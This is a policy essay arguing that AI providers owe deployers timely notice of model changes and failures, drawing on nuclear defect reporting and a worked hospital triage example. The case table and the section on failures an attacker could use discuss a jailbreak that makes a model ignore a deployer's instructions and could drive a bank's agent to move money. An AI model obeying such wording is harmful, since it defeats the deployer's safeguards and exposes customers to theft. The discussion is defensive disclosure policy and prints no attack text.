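The agency eventually moved in that direction with *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000), which tied event reports more closely to their importance to risk and gave plants more time to report events that did not need prompt agency action. But the NRC released the rule together with the event reporting guide that de-emphasized Part 21, and plants' defect reports fell steeply after 2001. The guide may not have caused the fall, but the episode is a reason to check, before cutting minor reports, whether other reports will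 disappear too.

No direct evidence seems to exist on how many notices AI deployers would read before ignoring them. In the closest case, most Claude Code users kept the reduced reasoning setting despite Anthropic's notices, though they may have done so by choice rather than because they were tired of notices.

As a rough calculation, suppose the hospital receives 50 notices a year and spends four hours on each, or 200 hours in all. Only one concerns a real problem, the fall to 92%. If the hospital would otherwise have caught the fall with a weekly test, that notice prevents up to 105 missed messages, so the year's work on notices comes to nearly two hours per message. If the hospital doesn't test and would have taken three months to discover the fall, the notice prevents about 1,350 missed messages, at roughly nine minutes each. Notices are therefore most useful to deployers that do the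 least testing, provided they can act on them.

The calculation assumes that the hospital reads the fiftieth notice as carefully as the first. If it has stopped reading by then, the 200 hours are wasted. This risk is the best argument for keeping minor changes in a log, which software can filter. The threshold for the log should be low, even if the threshold for a direct notice is higher, because a deployer can't search for a change that the provider never recorded.

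### Six invented cases

The table applies the list, the rule for failure modes and the hand-over to six cases.

| Case | Decision | Reason | Who judges the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new safety classifier blocks some messages that mention an overdose | Notice before the change | On the list | Deployer |
| The provider lowers the model's numerical precision, and its benchmark score falls by 0.3 points | Log entry before the change | On the list, with no clear effect | Deployer, if it chooses to test |
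| A researcher finds wording that makes the model ignore a deployer's instructions | Notice | Repeatable failure of the provider's own safeguard | Provider for the safeguard, deployer for the consequences |
| The model has always underrated symptoms described in Vietnamese | Notice | Repeatable failure not yet described | Deployer |
| An alias moves to a new snapshot, and the hospital's rate falls to 92% | Notice before the change | On the list | Deployer |
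| A customer reports one dangerous answer that the provider can't reproduce | Private record, no notice yet | Not known to be repeatable | Provider |

The provider would probably regard the new classifier as a safety improvement, and it may be one for a public chatbot. But the hospital's software might treat a blocked request as "not urgent" and send a patient who has taken an overdose to the back of the queue. A provider required to report only changes it considered hazardous would have no reason to report this one.

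The **precision change** is the hardest case to decide. The small fall in the benchmark score could be noise, and most deployers would never notice a difference. But the model could handle borderline messages differently after the change, so the hospital needs the date of the change to rerun its test. A log entry would no longer be enough if the provider's own tests showed a clear shift in answers.

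Researchers find **jailbreaks**, wording that gets around a model's safeguards, too often for each one to warrant a notice. This one warrants a notice because it works repeatedly and defeats a safeguard that deployers rely on. A patient could use it to jump the hospital's queue, which is a nuisance, but a stranger could use it to steal from a bank whose AI agent can move money. The provider can describe the effect to both deployers without circulating the wording.

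The **Vietnamese failure** barely changes the overall average. Suppose five of the hospital's 500 urgent messages a day are in Vietnamese, and the model flags only 60% of those but 95% of the others. The overall rate is 94.65%, which looks like ordinary variation. Yet the model misses two urgent Vietnamese messages a day, when a 95% rate would mean about one every four days. Vietnamese-speaking patients are eight times as likely as the others to have an urgent message missed. A rule that counted only total harm might let the provider leave this failure unreported, so the minimum number of people affected that requires a report should be low when the failure is concentrated in one group.

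The provider's tests of the new snapshot may show only improvements. The provider still has to send the notice, because it cannot know about the fall to 92% until the hospital tests for it.

The **single bad answer** is the only case that stays private. Suppose the provider sends the same message to the model 300 times and gets a safe answer each time. By a standard rule of thumb, the provider can be about 95% confident that the failure rate on that message is below 3 in 300, or 1%. Similar messages could still cause problems, so the provider should also test variations, keep the complaint on file, and reopen the case if a second customer reports something similar.

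## Writing, timing and sending the notice

Suppose the provider moves the hospital group's alias to a new snapshot on Monday 2 November 2026. It announced the move in advance, and its own tests showed only improvements. The hospital's tool now flags 92% of urgent messages, down from 95%, but the hospital has not yet noticed.

A medical advice line that uses the same snapshot does notice, and on 9 November it sends the provider 40 messages that the new snapshot got wrong. By 11 November, the provider's engineers have reproduced the failure and found that the model overlooks symptoms when patients play them down ("it's probably nothing, but..."). About one in ten urgent messages is worded this way, and the new snapshot flags 65% of them, down from 95%. This drop accounts for the whole three-point fall. The provider now has to tell its other deployers.

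### What the notice should contain

The written report that a nuclear supplier sends to the NRC is a good starting point for an AI provider's notice, but a deployer needs some things that a regulator doesn't.

| Part 21 report | Notice to deployers |
|---|---|
| Name and address of the person reporting | A technical contact, a notice number and the notice's status |
| The component and its maker | The snapshots, aliases and hosts affected |
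| The defect and the hazard it could create | The change or failure, the conditions that produce it and its measured size |
| The date the company obtained the information | That date, and the date the problem began |
| The number and location of components | The uses and groups of people likely to be affected |
| Corrective action and how long it will take | The corrected snapshot, or the date of the next update |
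| Any advice given to purchasers | Interim measures, in every notice |
| No equivalent | What the provider does not yet know |

The hospital needs the start date to work out which old messages to recheck. The date the provider found out mainly helps outsiders judge whether the notice was late.

The second row needs more detail than people usually give. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that fixing a flaw requires knowing the model, its version and how the customer reached it, such as through a website, an API or another company's product. Of these details, most of the systems had a set field only for the model's name. A deployer who receives a notice needs the same details, because the hospital cannot tell from "our latest model" whether its own requests were affected.

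A first notice for the hospital could be quite short:

> **Notice 2026-31 (first notice, 12 November 2026)** The snapshot "model-1102" treats urgent messages as routine more often than the previous snapshot did when the writer plays down a symptom. The alias "model-latest" has also been affected since 09:00 UTC on 2 November, and we are still checking cloud platforms. We wrote 400 urgent test messages of this kind, of which the previous snapshot flagged 380 and this one flagged 260. We found no difference on 1,000 other messages. The problem may affect patients and callers wherever software uses the model to rank messages by urgency. For now, we recommend calling "model-0901" by name, which we will keep available until at least 31 January 2027. If you cannot switch, we recommend having a person read unflagged messages promptly. A customer reported the problem on 9 November, and we reproduced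 it on 11 November. We do not yet know the cause or whether the problem occurs in languages other than English. We have no date for a correction yet, but we will send an update by 26 November.

The provider can write all of this without knowing how the hospital handles its messages. It should also send the notice in a machine-readable form, so that a deployer's software can compare the affected snapshots with the ones the deployer uses. Only two of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied published machine-readable changelogs.

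### How long the provider can take

At 92%, the hospital misses 15 more urgent messages a day than before. The table shows how many more it would miss while waiting for a first notice under different time limits, if it acted the day the notice arrived.

| Time limit for the first notice | Days | Extra missed messages |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1 | 15 |
| 72 hours | 3 | 45 |
| Five working days | 7 | 105 |
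| 30 days | 30 | 450 |
| Nuclear maximum | 69 | 1,035 |

If 200 hospitals of this size used the snapshot, they would together miss about 9,000 more messages in 72 hours and 207,000 more in 69 days. The nuclear limit allows time to evaluate the hazard, which an AI provider would usually leave to the deployer.

These figures leave out the time before the clock starts. By 11 November, the hospital has already missed about 135 extra messages. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act starts its 24-hour clock when a manufacturer becomes "aware". Under the official guidance, this means having a reasonable degree of certainty after an initial assessment, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026). Addleshaw Goddard adds that the knowledge can come from a customer's complaint, a news report or the manufacturer's own work. Starting the clock at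 awareness is better than waiting for a completed form, as Part 21 does, but a slow initial assessment would still delay the start.

An AI rule could close that gap with a second limit that runs from the complaint. One workable schedule would be:

| Stage | Latest time | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | 72 hours after the provider reproduces the failure, and no more than seven days after a documented report of a repeated failure, unless the provider has ruled it out | The affected snapshots, the effect and a precaution |
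| Interim report | 14 days after the first notice, then every 14 days | New measurements, conditions and precautions |
| Final report | 14 days after a correction becomes available | The cause, the test results for the correction and help with finding affected past work |
| Retraction | One working day after the provider concludes that the notice was wrong | What the provider got wrong and which precautions can stop |

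In the example, the 72 hours end on Saturday 14 November. If the engineers still had not reproduced the failure by 16 November, the provider would have had to send a notice marked "unconfirmed", so that customers would know it was looking into the problem. One bad answer that nobody can reproduce would not start the seven-day period.

The strongest objection to such short limits is that some early notices will contain mistakes, as Anthropic's first explanation of its 2026 security incidents did. The provider can reduce the harm by limiting the first notice to what it has observed and explaining the cause later.

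Retractions need as much care as warnings. The provider should send each one to everyone who received the original notice, under the same number and with the word "retracted" in the title. Otherwise the hospital could be as confused as readers of RSCC's cable notices.

### Planned changes

A provider that plans a change can give notice before anyone is at risk. Providers already do this when they retire models. OpenAI promises to tell affected customers by email and in its documentation. On 2 June 2026, it announced that it would shut down gpt-image-1-mini on 1 December. OpenAI's *Deprecations* also lists a six-month notice period for older audio and transcription models that will shut down on 20 January 2027. Users of the alias "chatgpt-4o-latest" got about three months' notice, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*.

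Providers can announce changes behind an alias much less formally. On 24 June 2026, OpenAI wrote in its *Changelog* that it had updated "chat-latest", which points to the Instant model used in ChatGPT, and recommended GPT-5.5 to developers. Deployers who choose an alias that follows ChatGPT should expect the model behind it to change. Still, if the provider announces the change only afterwards, they have a date to investigate but can't test the new model first.

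Thirty days' notice seems reasonable for an alias that deployers use in finished products, provided they can call the new snapshot by its own name throughout that period. A hospital with a labelled test set could finish testing in a few days. One that had to build a set of 430 urgent messages would need longer. At two minutes a message, a doctor would take about 14 hours to label those alone, and would also have to read many routine messages to find them.

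The old snapshot should then stay available for about 90 days after the switch. In the example, the provider announced the move but still missed the failure, which was found a week later. The simplest precaution in its notice, going back to "model-0901", works only because that snapshot still exists.

### Failures that an attacker could use

Attackers could learn how to command a bank's AI agent from a notice about a jailbreak that makes this possible. There is little risk of misuse in disclosing that a model overlooks patients who play down their symptoms.

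Software security has a procedure for this, called *coordinated disclosure*. Whoever finds the weakness reports it privately to the product's maker, which confirms it and prepares a fix. Both keep the weakness secret for an agreed period, the *embargo*, and then publish. Much of the security community allows 90 days, according to PortSwigger's *Best practice playbook expanded to include clear comms, safe harbor clauses*, though FIRST, an international association of security teams, recommends no fixed period.

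If the provider applied a 90-day embargo to the hospital's problem, the hospital would miss another 1,350 urgent messages, and the embargo would not hinder any attacker. A provider should therefore have to justify an embargo by explaining how the details would help someone cause harm. The form that Longpre and colleagues designed asks early on whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, which is a sensible way to sort reports. But if the question is applied too loosely, nearly every flaw would be embargoed, because a determined person can misuse most weaknesses.

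For a real jailbreak, the provider can split the notice. It tells deployers straight away what an attacker could achieve and how to limit the damage, for example by requiring a person to approve payments. It shares the wording of the attack only with the few people who need it to build a fix. A deployer such as a bank cannot test its own defences properly without an example, though perhaps a large bank could get one under a confidentiality agreement.

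The provider should write even the restricted notice as if attackers will read it. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that an embargo becomes far more likely to fail as more parties join, so a notice to thousands of deployers is practically public. The guide also advises companies to end an embargo immediately if the weakness leaks or attackers start using it, and to publish whatever advice they have. Even acknowledging that someone is working on the problem can help the product's users.

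Ordinary software companies publish defect notices partly because customers must install the fix. The provider of a hosted model doesn't have that reason, because it can apply the fix itself. The final report should therefore remain compulsory after the fix and tell deployers which past requests were exposed.

### Reporting flaws across companies

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed extending coordinated disclosure beyond security weaknesses to other flaws in AI. A workshop that year on outside evaluation of AI led to *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* lists the workshop's three requests: standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes for AI, and better infrastructure for sharing findings.

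FLARE-AI, released in 2026, is an attempt to build that infrastructure. A researcher fills in one form, with six required fields and up to 30 in all, and can send the report to several developers, incident databases and coordinators at once. The existing systems in the survey had forms with between seven and 53 fields. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

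The advice line could use FLARE-AI to report its 40 messages, but the hospital wouldn't necessarily hear about them. The system mainly sends reports to organisations that can investigate or fix a flaw, and Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through API dependencies to future work. A duty to notify deployers would require the provider to tell the hospital.

When a failure probably affects several providers, the one that finds it should tell a coordinator such as CERT/CC as well as its own customers. The coordinator can contact the other providers and, for security weaknesses, issue a shared public identifier. CERT/CC suggests shorter embargoes when many parties are involved. A provider shouldn't delay an ordinary warning until its rivals are ready. If three companies' models all overlook patients who play down symptoms, a hospital needs the first company's notice immediately, along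 with a caution that switching to another company's model might not help.

### Emergency fixes

Sometimes a provider cannot give advance notice of a change. If attackers are already using the jailbreak against banks, the provider should block it within the hour rather than give 30 days' warning. It may also have to withdraw the old snapshot.

The block could still break other products, for example by stopping patients' messages about overdoses. The provider should send a notice within 24 hours of an emergency change. The notice should describe which legitimate requests the change may block and what the software will receive instead of an answer. To keep the exception narrow, the provider should record why it could not wait and limit the change to what the emergency required. Other improvements can wait the ordinary 30 days.

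### Hosts and resellers

The hospital gets its model directly from the provider, but Larkfield rents its model through a cloud platform, and other deployers may buy from a reseller that rents from the platform. Each extra company adds a delay. If the provider, the platform and the reseller each took five working days to pass on a notice, it would arrive after three weeks, and a hospital at the end of that chain would miss another 315 urgent messages. If each took 24 hours, the hospital would miss another 45.

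The platform has the account records, so it should forward the notice, unaltered, to every customer that called the affected snapshot. The provider doesn't need to learn their names. Unless an embargo applies, the provider should publish an entry with the notice's number at the same time, so that Larkfield can find it even if the reseller does nothing. Deployers should register a shared address for notices instead of one employee's. The platform should test that address once a year to avoid losing track of customers, as Boeing did.

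Hosts also need to send notices. CERT/CC notes in its description of disclosure roles that a cloud company can be both the maker of a product and the organisation that has to install a fix. If a host lowers a model's numerical precision, it may be the only party that knows about the change.

A provider's notice can also be wrong for customers who use its model through another company's platform. Cohere retired one version of its Command R model from its own API on 15 September 2025, but Amazon's Bedrock platform kept serving it until 19 August 2026. Abraham and Bucknall found no public notice explaining why the dates differed. A deployer on Bedrock who read only Cohere's announcement would have thought the model was gone, and might have ignored later warnings about it.

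### Downloaded weights

A company that releases a model's weights for download may not know who is running them. It cannot repair or withdraw those copies, and some users will have trained the model further. For this reason, Abraham and Bucknall leave open-weight models to future work.

Publication is the main way to reach these users. CERT/CC recommends it when a weakness affects many downstream companies the maker doesn't know, partly because those companies then come forward and the maker can stay in touch with them. The developer can post the notice wherever it offers the download, with the content hash of each affected file so users can check their copies. Download sites could email the accounts that downloaded the file, but this would miss anyone who got it from someone else.

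*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes disclosure centres that send flaw reports to subscribers by tag. Meta might subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency to reports tagged as affecting cybersecurity. If deployers could subscribe too, a hospital running its own copy of Llama would receive warnings without telling Meta that it uses the model.

Attack details are harder to handle because an old copy stays vulnerable for as long as someone runs it. The developer can publish the attack's effect and a defence, such as a filter that users can install, and hold back a working example for longer than it would for a hosted model. It cannot delay the warning until every copy is fixed, because that will never happen. The duty should also continue after the developer stops supporting the model. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers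 to keep reporting after they stop supporting a product.

### When the notice reaches the hospital

On 12 November, the hospital's staff first search their software and logs for both the alias and the snapshot to find out where the hospital uses the model. They may find that the billing department uses the same alias to summarise letters, a task the failure probably doesn't affect.

The hospital should switch back to "model-0901" that afternoon and test afterwards, although the usual advice would be to retest before changing anything, because switching is easy and the old snapshot has already passed the hospital's test. If the old snapshot were gone, a nurse could read every unflagged message within the hour, or the hospital could stop using the tool until it had a replacement. Moving to another provider's model would take longer, because the hospital would need to run its full acceptance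 test again.

The notice also makes the retest much smaller. The hospital now has to detect a fall from 95% to 65% on one kind of message, which requires about 24 messages in each sample by the unpaired formula, instead of 1,060. A doctor could label even twice that many in a morning.

In the ten days since 2 November, the hospital's tool has missed about 150 more urgent messages than the old snapshot would have. Staff can run the unflagged messages from those days through the old snapshot and read the ones it flags, starting with any that nobody has answered. This will not find every missed message, because the old snapshot misses some too.

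Then the hospital tells the people who rely on the tool. Nurses need to know that between 2 and 12 November, messages the tool didn't flag were less likely to be safe to leave, and doctors should contact any patient whose care may have suffered. Larkfield would have to send its clinics a similar warning in plain language, with the dates and the kind of message to look for. The hospital and Larkfield should also send their test results to the provider, which might learn from them that the failure is worse in Vietnamese or that the precaution it suggested doesn't work.

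## Enforcing the duty and what it would cost

A duty to report known failures gives a provider a reason to test less, because it owes no notice for a failure it hasn't found. The hospital's provider learned that its new snapshot overlooked patients who play down their symptoms only because a customer sent it 40 examples. If its own tests had revealed the problem earlier, it would have owed its customers a notice earlier.

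### The value of not knowing

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model a company that can pay to find out how much harm its product is likely to cause. If disclosure is voluntary, the company publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Customers grow somewhat suspicious of silence, but they can't tell whether the company is hiding a bad result or never tested. Mandatory disclosure reduces the company's gain from testing because it must publish whatever it learns.

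The invented figures below follow their reasoning for a provider whose test is equally likely to go well or badly.

| | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Profit without a test | $16 million | $15 million |
| Profit after a good result | $25 million | $25 million |
| Profit after a bad result | $9 million | $15 million, by staying silent |
| Average profit after a test | $17 million | $20 million |
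| Value of the test to the provider | $1 million | $5 million |

If the test cost $2 million, the provider would run it only if disclosure were voluntary, and it would then not tell customers about a bad result. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Their basic model probably understates the value of bad news to a hospital, because customers in the model can only decide whether to buy. A hospital can also go back to an older snapshot or have a nurse read the unflagged messages.

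They also point out that mandatory disclosure would clearly be better if a government could perfectly regulate how much companies test, but in practice regulators know too little to do that. American bicycle makers, for example, must test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. An AI rule that required tests only in English would similarly miss a failure in Vietnamese.

### Inspections, records and complaints

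eCFR's *Part 21—Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977) requires suppliers to evaluate the deviations they find, but it doesn't tell them to search for any. Much of that work falls under the quality assurance rules in appendix B.

NRC inspectors look for problems that a company decided not to report. The NRC's *Inspection of 10 CFR Part 21 and Programs for Reporting Defects* tells them to check that the company's system for recording faulty work feeds directly into its Part 21 procedure. They also review a sample of deviations that the company judged harmless and check that its evidence supports that judgement. The NRC allows about 40 hours for the inspection.

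An AI regulator could do the same with a provider's closed fault tickets. If the provider had wrongly closed 15 of 300 tickets as harmless, an inspector who read 40 at random would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one of them. But the inspector would miss any failures that the provider's staff had discussed in a chat channel without opening a ticket.

A complaint is harder for the provider to lose, because the customer keeps a dated copy. Under Part 21, the NRC can demand more information from one company based on another company's defect report. An AI regulator with the same power could ask the provider what it did with the advice line's 40 messages.

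The regulator should also set a minimum amount of testing, so that a provider can't avoid the duty by staying ignorant. It could require providers to test each new snapshot in the uses and languages they advertise, and to report the results separately for groups such as older patients. A contract could require the same tests and an answer to every complaint. Few customers could negotiate access to other customers' complaints, but an independent auditor could read them and report whether the provider followed its procedure.

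### Four possible enforcers

| Enforcer | What it can observe | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator with inspection powers | Internal records, and complaints from all customers | Fine the provider or order it to send a notice |
| Government purchaser | Its own test results, and whatever records the contract opens to it | Withhold payment or end the contract |
| Private customer or insurer | Notices, the customer's own tests, audit reports and insurance claims | End the contract, claim damages, raise premiums or refuse cover |
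| Court | Documents and testimony that the parties obtain for a lawsuit | Award damages or order the provider to act |

A regulator is the best main enforcer because it can look for failures before anyone is hurt and compare complaints from different customers. It can also inspect foreign suppliers if they cooperate. The NRC lists a 2017 supplier inspection in Monfalcone, Italy. But the power to punish is not enough, since the NRC went at least eight years without fining a plant operator for an unreported defect.

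Government purchasers could start sooner, because they can write the duty into their next contracts. Other customers would benefit if the contract required the provider to publish each notice. But a purchaser whose agencies use the model to summarise letters has little reason to pursue a failure that affects only hospitals.

**Private contracts** work best for large customers, but a company like Larkfield usually has to accept standard terms. Insurers could help it somewhat. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Decker and Rauhut, who found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators on how they manage risk as a whole, beyond the legal minimum. Their work with judges, lawyers and insurers suggested that good records can reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. That research concerned nuclear security, so it is weak evidence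 of what AI insurers might do. A hospital's insurer could at least require the hospital to register for notices and act on them.

Courts can obtain internal documents that a customer would otherwise never see, but usually only after someone has suffered harm and sued. They can also demand more than an industry's normal practice. In a 1932 case that Kierans and colleagues describe, a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care because the boat had no working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none either. A receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. A patient's lawyer could similarly argue that emailing a warning to customers costs almost nothing.

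Economists disagree more about when to rely on liability than about its value. Spier models a manufacturer that can buy back a dangerous product and finds that a court-enforced "post-sale duty to warn" produces the best outcome for society. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* finds that the choice between mandatory disclosure and later liability depends partly on whether the company faces substantial liability. A provider whose terms cap what it owes customers may not face much liability, and a patient can't sue over a missed message without knowing that software sorted it. Lawsuits are therefore a poor substitute for the other three enforcers.

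### Lawsuits and candour

Suppose a patient wrote to the hospital on 6 November about chest pain that was "probably nothing", and the tool didn't flag the message. If the patient sues, the most useful document for their case may be the notice in which the provider admitted that the new snapshot flagged only 260 of 400 such messages, while the old one flagged 380. A lawyer who foresaw this would advise the provider to delay the notice or make it vaguer.

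Liability can also encourage warnings. Femal (1979), a lawyer who defended the exemption for ordinary nuclear parts, wrote that reputable manufacturers already recalled defective parts voluntarily to reduce their exposure to lawsuits. He gave no figures, and GM's handling of its defective ignition switch is a counterexample. Still, a provider that doesn't disclose a defect risks more injuries and higher liability costs.

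Disclosure rules can still matter under strict liability, where a company pays for harm however careful it was. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, mandatory and voluntary disclosure then have the same effect, because customers always receive full compensation and so don't need to know the risk. That doesn't describe a patient with a late diagnosis, who may never learn the cause and would much rather have been treated in time than compensated. If companies pay only for negligence, in the model mandatory disclosure again gives them a reason to look less for risks.

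The argument for keeping good-faith notices out of lawsuits is that deployers would get earlier and franker warnings. The hospital needs the figure of 260 in 400 on 12 November, rather than a month later, after legal review. The argument against is that an injured patient could lose the best evidence of what the provider knew, and that a provider could keep embarrassing facts out of court by putting them in a notice.

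A narrower protection would largely address both concerns. Under American law, a manufacturer's report of a medical device failure to the FDA isn't necessarily an admission that the device caused the harm. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a lawyer generally can't use a company's later repairs to prove negligence. An AI law could likewise establish that a notice is not an admission of fault, but still let the patient obtain the test results, logs and complaints behind it. A provider that sent the notice late or knowingly left something out would lose the protection.

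The patient should still be able to use the notice to show when the hospital received a warning. That gives the hospital a good reason to act on 12 November. It also gives the provider a reason to send too many notices so that it can blame its customers later. Sending a notice should therefore not by itself end the provider's liability.

### Staff and outside testers

An engineer may know that a manager dismissed a dangerous failure as a "quality issue", as happened with GM's stalling cars. The *User Guide* to Part 21 from MTS, a nuclear supplier, gives employees a way to report faults in delivered products. They can also report confidentially to the NRC. Since 1978, the Energy Reorganization Act has separately prohibited employers from retaliating against workers who raise nuclear safety concerns.

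California's SB 53 protects some staff at AI developers, but it focuses on catastrophic risks and would probably not help an engineer worried about missed symptoms. An AI notice law should protect any employee or contractor who reasonably believes that the provider is withholding a required notice, even if that belief is wrong. Reports should go to the regulator first, because a leaked jailbreak could put other customers at risk.

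Outside testers need protection from a different threat, losing their accounts. Abraham and Bucknall suggest that their proposed safe harbour could require testers to publish their methods and notify the provider within a fixed period. Both conditions are sensible as long as testers don't have to give notice before testing, which would let the provider prepare. The safe harbour should also cover commercial deployers that test their own products, but not anyone who collects answers to train a rival model, which is the legitimate worry behind many of the providers' restrictions.

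### What Part 21 costs

The NRC estimates that Part 21 paperwork takes industry 28,975 hours a year, which costs $8.4 million at $290 an hour. In its *Final Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 21* (2023), the agency estimates that the rule covers about 2,000 organisations and expects 355 of them to file reports or keep records. The White House budget office approved the estimate without change on 22 May 2024, according to the NRC's *10 CFR Part 21, Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (2023). The accompanying tables, *Annual Part 21 Reporting Burden*, break down the estimate.

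| Work | Number a year | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notices to the NRC | 16 | 2 | 32 |
| Interim reports | 9 | 95 | 855 |
| Written reports | 18 | 140 | 2,520 |
| Notices to purchasers from suppliers that can't evaluate a deviation | 2 | 95 | 190 |
| Suppliers' records of purchasers | 350 | 69.5 | 24,325 |
| Other records and posting | | | about 1,053 |

Suppliers' records of customers and their purchases account for 84% of the hours. The reports to the NRC cost industry just under $1 million a year, and the agency spends another $611,000 reviewing them.

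The true cost is probably higher. The NRC expects only two notices a year from suppliers that can't evaluate a deviation, yet Ansys alone wrote roughly two error reports a week in 2022 and left the evaluation to its customers. The tables also have no separate line for evaluating deviations that turn out to be harmless, and that work may take engineers far longer than filing the record.

NEI, the industry's trade association, had smaller complaints. It wanted the NRC to estimate six hours for a first notice instead of two, which would add only 64 hours a year, and to expect about 50 reports instead of 43. The NRC refused, saying that a first notice only passes on known facts and that the NRC's public list includes reports that Part 21 doesn't require.

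In 1992, the NRC expected 350 reports a year and 22,988 hours of work, at a cost of $2.6 million, according to its *Request for OMB Review*. Most of the hours then went to reporting, but most now go to recordkeeping, so the number of reports is a poor guide to the total cost.

### What an AI duty might cost

An AI provider could keep a list of its customers much more cheaply than a nuclear supplier can, because it already has an account for everyone who pays to use its API. Other costs could be far larger, because an AI model has many more customers and changes much more often than a nuclear supplier's product.

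Suppose a provider sends 50 notices a year and spends 140 hours on each, the NRC's figure for a written report. That comes to 7,000 hours, or about $2 million at the NRC's hourly rate. If 10,000 deployers each spend four hours on every notice, they will spend 2 million hours a year, or 69 times the hours the NRC estimates for all of Part 21. A large provider could plausibly have 10,000 deployers. Kierans and colleagues note that, under the EU AI Act, a model available to that many registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market.

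Readers therefore bear nearly all of the cost, which depends mostly on how many notices each has to study. If software could discard 45 of the 50 notices because they concern snapshots or features that a deployer doesn't use, the total would fall to 200,000 hours. Requiring notices in a machine-readable form would probably save more money than exempting providers from writing them.

These totals leave out the extra testing, which could cost a provider more than the notices do. They also leave out the benefits, such as urgent messages that a hospital no longer misses.

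### Small providers, quick fixes and trade secrets

The burden would be heaviest for small providers. One written report would take 140 hours, or three and a half weeks of an employee's time. The NRC estimates that about a fifth of its 355 respondents may be small businesses, and notes that a small supplier can save effort by declaring that it can't evaluate a deviation and passing it to its customers. The customers, who may also be small, then have to do the evaluation.

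An AI rule could instead give small providers a short standard form, less frequent inspections and a lighter testing requirement. It should not excuse them from warning customers about a failure they have confirmed. If a model misses a heart attack, the harm is just as serious when the provider has ten employees, and a provider with 30 customers can warn them by telephone.

Providers might also object that the duty would **slow down safety fixes**. The schedule in the previous section lets emergency fixes go live at once. The provider can release an ordinary correction as a new snapshot the day it is ready, so the hospital can switch before the alias moves. Deployers that use an alias and never read notices would still wait for ordinary corrections. Providers might save up small improvements to avoid sending a notice for each, which would leave known weaknesses in place for longer.

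A provider can usually report a defect without revealing trade secrets. The NRC says that Part 21 reports don't ask for information that companies normally treat as confidential, and it has procedures to protect any that they do include. The hospital needs to know when the model fails and how often, not how the provider trained it. The final report is harder, because the cause may lie in secret training data or in a rule that sends requests to a cheaper model. The provider could give the regulator those details in confidence and tell customers only what they need to protect themselves. The hospital does need to know that a different model is answering its patients, so the provider should have to disclose that.

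Competitors would still learn something from a provider's notices, such as how often it releases new snapshots and where its models are weak. That is a real drawback, but the same information would help customers choose between providers.

### Would suppliers leave the market?

The nuclear industry provides some evidence that they might. Trouble getting parts was one reason for the 1978 exemption for commercial grade items, which a federal appeals court upheld in 1981. The court accepted that the NRC had to "draw a line somewhere", according to the agency's *Procurement of Commercial Grade Items by Nuclear Power Plant Licensees* (1995).

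Femal wrote in his letter that General Electric had flatly refused to supply components if the order invoked Part 21, a claim he took from the advocacy groups that wanted to end the exemption. He also feared that if the best manufacturers left, plants would have to rely on "second choice suppliers" that accepted the legal risk because they needed the business.

The complaint came up again in 1993, when the industry told the NRC that many suppliers would not set up Part 21 procedures for such a small market. In the draft rule circulated with Feld's *Office Reconcurrence of Proposed Rule* (1994), the NRC agreed that the problems of 1978 were present again "to some extent". The NRC widened the definition of a commercial grade item in 1995.

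It is hard to tell how much of this the reporting duty caused. The industry also blamed the high cost of appendix B quality programmes and falling demand for parts. The Nuclear Construction Issues Group's *Guideline for the Utilization of Commercial Grade Items* says that some suppliers dropped those programmes because utilities were building fewer plants. The NRC's rough estimates of the number of organisations under Part 21 fell from 12,000 in 1992 to 2,000 in 2023, but the wider exemption may account for part of the fall.

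General Electric could turn down nuclear orders because it had many other customers for the same catalogue parts. An AI provider would find it much harder to give up all the companies that build on its models. Like General Electric, it could more easily refuse only the risky orders, by banning medical use in its terms. Larkfield would then have to find another provider, perhaps a worse one, or quietly break the terms and receive no warnings about medical failures.

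Lawmakers could make that kind of exit less attractive by applying the duty to every provider that sells model access to organisations, even if its terms exclude some uses. A provider that banned medical use would still have to announce new snapshots and describe the general failures it found, so it would save only the cost of testing the model on patients' messages. Some providers might still ban medical use to save that cost, leaving hospitals without a supplier. A regulator should therefore keep the required medical tests modest at first and watch whether providers start to exclude medical customers.
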